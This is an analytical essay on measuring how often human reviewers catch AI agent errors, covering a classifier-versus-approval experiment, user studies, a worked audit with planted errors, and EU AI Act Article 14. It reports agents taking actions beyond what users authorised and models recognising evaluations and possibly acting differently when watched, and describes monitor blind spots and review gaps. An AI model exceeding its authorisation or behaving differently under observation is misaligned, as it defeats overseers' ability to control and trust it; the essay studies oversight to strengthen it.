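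The testers would have added little as a second check. They rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The true number of dangerous commands is rarely known, but here it was 1,053, so the results can also be used to check the capture-recapture formula. The formula gives an estimate of 143 × 937 ÷ 137 = 978, which is too low because some commands were hard for both the testers and the classifier to catch.

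The share of dangerous prompts that testers caught also fell during long sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so careless testers would be overrepresented in the late results. Randomizing the dangerous prompt's position wouldn't fully solve this problem if only some testers reached 50 prompts.

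The published results don't include the testers' false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless prompts they rejected. If it was 3%, the same as for ordinary users, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, compared with 2.81 for the hypothetical safety driver with 1,000 merges. The testers would then have been poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, as well as reluctant to refuse.

It is unclear how well the 13.6% applies to developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but the commands were "clearly dangerous", and real harmful actions may be subtler. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported testing the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17%, with an interval of about 8% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone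 who checks every action carefully. In the August post, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

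The two percentages also depend on how many sessions the company flagged. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions and 24 serious cases. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the serious cases, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. To rule this out, a reader would need the rate of serious harm among all sessions in each mode.

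The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

### Catching errors in finished work

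The August experiment tested people on brief prompts in the middle of other work. People who review finished work have more time and more to look at, but they still miss many errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. For example, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the choice of defects mattered at least as much as the choice of participants.

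The researchers also traced where the other 43 attempts failed:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in a different way, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work without considering what might be wrong. In five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. A log of "reviews completed" would have included nearly all of these attempts.

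Participants' confidence was no better a guide, since in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Keyboard activity was misleading. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading the code.

Participants resolved 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This pattern is tentative because the second group had only six people, though it is what we would expect from automation complacency.

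In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. One task in the first of their three studies, each with 12 people, was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

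In the second study, participants judged an agent's completed answers using different summaries of its work. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

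The third study compared the standard display with a new one built around the list. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that this gain came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers, since they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Its only clear benefit for catching errors was that people found them faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271.

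### Results more favourable to human approval

People can do much better at approving actions when the approval prompt contains the right information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file whose name and recipient looked fine but which it had built from the raw invoices.

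| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% |

People given more information rejected more harmless requests, but they also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the organised evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organising the full log could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people.

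*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of those seven and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. A second group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, and blocked 40%. They usually chose to have the agent ask them each time, and then approved the action.

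In a third group, an AI model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It sent people all seven excessive actions and only three others, but they approved the excessive ones 46% of the time. Sending people fewer prompts and flagging the right actions did not by itself lead to good decisions.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few travellers would mind. Excluding that action raises their catch rate from 60% to 68%. Test designers have to decide whether unrequested help counts as a failure.

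### Why the catch rates differ so much

The table below gives the share of errors that people caught in each experiment:

| Experiment | People | What they checked | How common errors were | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 | Coding commands | One planted prompt per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Finished code | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
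| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | Answers found on the web | Half of answers | 54% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | Everyday actions | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | Office requests | Half of requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 20 | Office requests | Half of requests | 76% |

The lowest catch rate comes from the only experiment in which errors were rare, as expected from research on baggage screening and mammography. If one request in 50 were harmful instead of one in two, signal detection theory predicts that the people with organised evidence would reject only about 7% of the harmful requests, assuming they kept the same sensitivity and adjusted fully to the new odds. Real people probably adjust less than this.

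Another difference between the experiments is that participants in the last four rows knew that judging the agent was their main job, while Anthropic's testers thought they were doing a coding study. A developer busy with a project is more like the testers, and an employee hired to review an agent's output is more like the other participants.

People may also be more useful where they can see something that automated checks can't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes teams in which one person worked with several AI agents. In three experiments, 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections were for errors that the person spotted in others' work. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person looked at plots and judged whether the results made physical sense. These percentages leave out errors that nobody caught, so they aren't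 catch rates. But they suggest that a scientist looking at a plot can add more to an automated check than Anthropic's testers did by reading the same commands as the classifier.

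## Designing an oversight test for more capable AI agents

Safety drivers can see the car go wrong, and they know how to drive. A mistake usually shows within seconds, braking normally ends the danger, and the car drives the same way whether or not anyone is watching. People who supervise AI agents may have none of these advantages, especially when the work is long or specialised.

### Which advantages carry over to agents

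Even a silent failure in a car shows in how the car moves, but an agent can put a wrong figure in a record that nobody opens for months. Long tasks make this worse because agents reuse their own earlier results, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls contamination. If an agent enters the wrong tax rate early on and uses it in 200 later calculations, the results are consistent, and a reviewer who checks only for consistency misses the error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch such errors, so people need to supervise the work as it happens.

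A safety driver also watches only one car. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at once. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Software filters the flagged transcripts first, so those 50 probably include more than their share of serious cases, but people don't see the other 99.95%.

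Anyone with a driving licence can see when a car runs a red light, but spotting a wrong tax treatment may take a tax lawyer. On some tasks, the typical reviewer is already less accurate than the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI model and people recruited online check the same 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The model was correct 87.7% of the time, and the people 75.1%.

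Driving errors can have fast consequences, which give the driver feedback and the analyst crashes to count. But if an agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier, the company may find out a month later, when the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. By then the reviewer may have approved several more errors of the same kind. Slower consequences do give the company longer to correct an error before it causes harm.

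Stopping an agent can take a while, and it doesn't undo what the agent has already sent or deleted. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A report that gave only the reviewer's reaction time would have hidden this last delay. Agents working in parallel can also produce more flags than their reviewers can handle. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewing an incident with 5,000 flags would take almost two years, although a company would presumably bring in more people.

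Some AI models behave differently when they are being watched. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 showed signs of recognising a test in its written output in roughly 9% of transcripts from one safety evaluation. Evidence is mixed on whether this recognition affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment that found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model being tested appeared to recognise the evaluation.

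A company testing its reviewers should therefore count the errors the agent makes in ordinary work. The agent may make fewer errors in a special exercise, which would lead the company to underestimate how many remain in its records.

### What software makes easier

In other respects, agents are easier to supervise than cars. A company can hold an agent's change until a reviewer has read the documents behind it, while a safety driver has to decide in moving traffic. The company can also try the change on a copy of the database, or run the same task many times with and without a reviewer, whereas Waymo could only simulate what would have happened without a takeover.

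Many agents still run for only a few steps at a time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Replaying a task can't undo a payment that has left the bank, and pauses slow the work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that around 80% of the time in sessions with its agent is spent waiting for a person. A company in that position has a strong incentive to remove the pauses.

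Several people can also review the same item, though this may help less than expected. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and taking the majority view raised people's accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five people who are each right 75.1% of the time made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, probably because people were wrong about many of the same sentences.

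### A worked test for an agent that changes company records

In this invented example, an agent makes 60,000 changes to a company's supplier records in three months. Automated checks hold 3,000 of them for a person to approve or block, and the rest go through without review.

Before the test starts, the company has to define a harmful error and the last moment to stop one:

| Harmful error | Example | Last moment to stop it |
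|---|---|---|
| Wrong bank details | The agent copies an account number from a forged invoice | The next payment run |
| Wrong merge | The agent combines two suppliers with similar names | Deletion of the backup after 30 days |
| Wrong terms | The agent enters a 3% discount as 30% | The next order from that supplier |

A misspelt street name that affects nothing doesn't count. An error that somebody notices after the deadline counts as missed, even if the company gets its money back.

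The log should record what the reviewer saw as well as what they decided. It should include the old and new versions of the record, the documents available, which ones the reviewer opened, when they decided, and how many other changes were waiting for review. If the reviewer had no access to the contract, they could hardly have caught a wrong discount, and the company should fix the display instead of retraining the reviewer.

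The time spent on each decision is also a useful measure. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. A long run of ten-second approvals is therefore a warning sign, although a slow approval doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the right thing.

Over the three months, the reviewers block 150 changes. Experts examine all of these and find that 120 were harmful errors and 30 were harmless. The experts also audit random samples of the changes that went through, without knowing whether a reviewer had seen them:

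| | Changes | Audited | Harmful errors found | Estimated harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by a reviewer | 2,850 | 950 | 12 | 36 |
| Never held for review | 57,000 | 2,850 | 5 | 100 |

The reviewers caught 120 of the estimated 156 harmful errors that reached them, or 77%. An estimated 100 more never reached them, so the whole process caught only 47% of the 256 total. The company could truthfully publish either percentage, but only the second measures how well its records are protected.

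The estimates are based on 17 errors, so they should be reported with an interval. The Poisson limits for each count give 19 to 63 missed errors in the approved changes and 32 to 233 in the changes that nobody reviewed. Summing the lower limits and summing the upper limits would overstate the uncertainty, because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. The usual approximation is to square each estimate's distance from its limit, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of 66 to 272 missed errors in total, and a catch rate between 31% and 65%.

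If the experts correct the 17 errors they found, an estimated 119 harmful errors remain in the records, with a range of 49 to 255.

At four minutes per change, the audit takes about 250 hours, three-quarters of it on changes that nobody had reviewed. Those changes need to be included because they contain most of the missed errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in a US food-assistance programme, shows how reviewing only flagged cases can fall short. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, this approach brought only 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

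### Adding planted errors

The audit found no wrong bank details among the changes that nobody reviewed, but it sampled only one in twenty of them, so it can't rule out as many as 74. The company therefore also plants 60 errors over the three months, one for every 1,000 real changes, with 20 of each type. These face the same automated checks as real changes. If any get through, the software removes them before they reach the live records.

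Pistillo and colleagues recommend a similar test for AI companies. They point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside patients' samples. They know of no published test of this kind for the people at AI companies who review what the monitors flag.

The results for the supplier records differ greatly by type of error:

| Error type | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors missed | Catch rate from audit | Planted errors caught |
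|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bank details | 78 | 9 | 90% | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong merge | 30 | 35 | 46% | 9 of 20 |
| Wrong terms | 12 | 92 | 12% | 3 of 20 |
| All | 120 | 136 | 47% | 30 of 60 |

The planted errors are most useful for bank details. Based on the audit alone, the catch rate for these errors could be as low as 48%. Catching 18 of 20 planted errors raises that lower limit to 68%, if the planted errors are realistic. Weighting the overall score of 30 out of 60 by the estimated mix of real errors gives 48%, close to the audit's 47%.

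Reviewers also caught a smaller share of errors on busier days. On days with up to 30 held changes per reviewer, they caught 80 errors and missed an estimated 9, a catch rate of 90% (interval 75% to 98%). On busier days, they caught 40 and missed an estimated 27, a catch rate of 60% (44% to 76%). The changes may also have been harder on busy days, so the company should compare catch rates on similar changes before attributing the difference to workload.

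More staff on busy days might prevent some of those 27 misses. But 100 of the 136 missed errors never reached a reviewer, so even perfect reviewers would raise the overall catch rate to only 61%. The best first step is to hold more changes to contract terms for review.

Holding more changes for review gives people more work, so the checks also need to select the right ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second was better at identifying its doubtful cases.

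### When no expert can tell whether the work is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the experts recognise every harmful error they audit. If they recognise only 80%, the estimated number of missed errors rises from 136 to 170, and the catch rate falls from 47% to 41%. If they recognise 20%, the catch rate falls to 15%. The audit would find the same 17 errors in each case, so the company can't tell from the audit which catch rate is right.

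Planting known errors among the audited changes can show how well the experts spot errors, as long as they can judge the work. If the agent rewrites the software that reconciles the company's accounts and the new version is too intricate for anybody to follow, the experts can't sort changes into harmful and harmless. The company then can't calculate a catch rate, however many changes it audits.

People may be able to check a result even when the work behind it is too long to read. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. They estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text the agents produced. A computer verified the proof, so nobody has to read all that text.

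Accounting software rarely comes with a proof that it is correct, but a company can check parts of its work, such as whether each invoice appears once and the totals match the bank statement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for checking AI work step by step comes mainly from mathematics and code. Open-ended agent work often lacks steps with verifiable answers.

Even good checks miss some errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) identifies two rates that matter: how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If each of 40 parts still has an independent 1% chance of being wrong after checking, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. Checking the parts also doesn't measure whether the whole is correct, since every invoice could match while the software applies the wrong accounting rule.

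Another substitute is to give reviewers problems with known answers. A tester can damage a working program and see whether reviewers notice, even if they would struggle to write the program themselves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer by inserting errors into drafts based on companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught 32% of the defective drafts when it could look up one line of a statement, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine.

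Nine lookups were enough to check every line, so the perfect score shows that the reviewer could compare figures when it had the right ones, but not whether it would notice a bad judgement that no single line could reveal. Known-answer problems, like other planted failures, also leave out errors that no tester has thought of.

AI can also help people review. Jain and colleagues kept their AI model's verdict when it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Combining the two raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people could also see search results and quotations the model had found.

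People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. As people became more skilled, quotations and search results stopped helping them, and more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A company that measured the benefit only once could therefore keep using a tool after it began to do harm.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people oversaw an AI model in subjects where they probably knew nothing the model didn't. None of the oversight methods tested did better than simply consulting the model.

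Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight tasks. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. A dishonest debater may also be able to make a false argument that its opponent can't efficiently refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes theoretical progress on this problem, but a proof about a debate's rules doesn't measure how well a particular reviewer will judge.

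AI-assisted review also doesn't measure the errors that an AI reviewer shares with the agent it reviews. Jain and colleagues could calculate accuracy because careful human raters had already labelled every sentence. Without such labels, a company might know only that its AI reviewer agreed with its agent. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, so agreement could mean that both made the same mistake.

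The company should therefore report separately on the changes it can't measure. If somebody can check the results of 350 of the agent's 500 software changes, the company can give a catch rate for those 350 and state that it has none for the other 150. It can still limit the damage from the 150, for example by running the old software alongside the new and holding any payment for which the two give different results.

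### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
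- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely

Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

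Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require companies to measure how often human reviewers catch errors, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Article 9, which covers risk management, requires companies to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable. The Act doesn't explicitly require a company to know its reviewers' catch rate, but a company that relies on those reviewers to make a risk acceptable would have trouble justifying that judgement without it.

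*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers are adequately trained and have a stop button. Alternatively, the company could test whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. The supplier-records company could satisfy every item on the checklist while its process caught only 12% of wrong contract terms. A test would reveal this, but it costs more, and the result may not apply to a different workplace or a new version of the system.

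European standards may eventually require more evidence. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on human oversight, has clauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias. It was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reported that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published.

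Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

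Even then, Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the agent that updates supplier records. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, managing workers and scoring people's credit, but not routine bookkeeping. If the company gave the same agent access to staff records and used it to help manage employees, Article 14 could apply.
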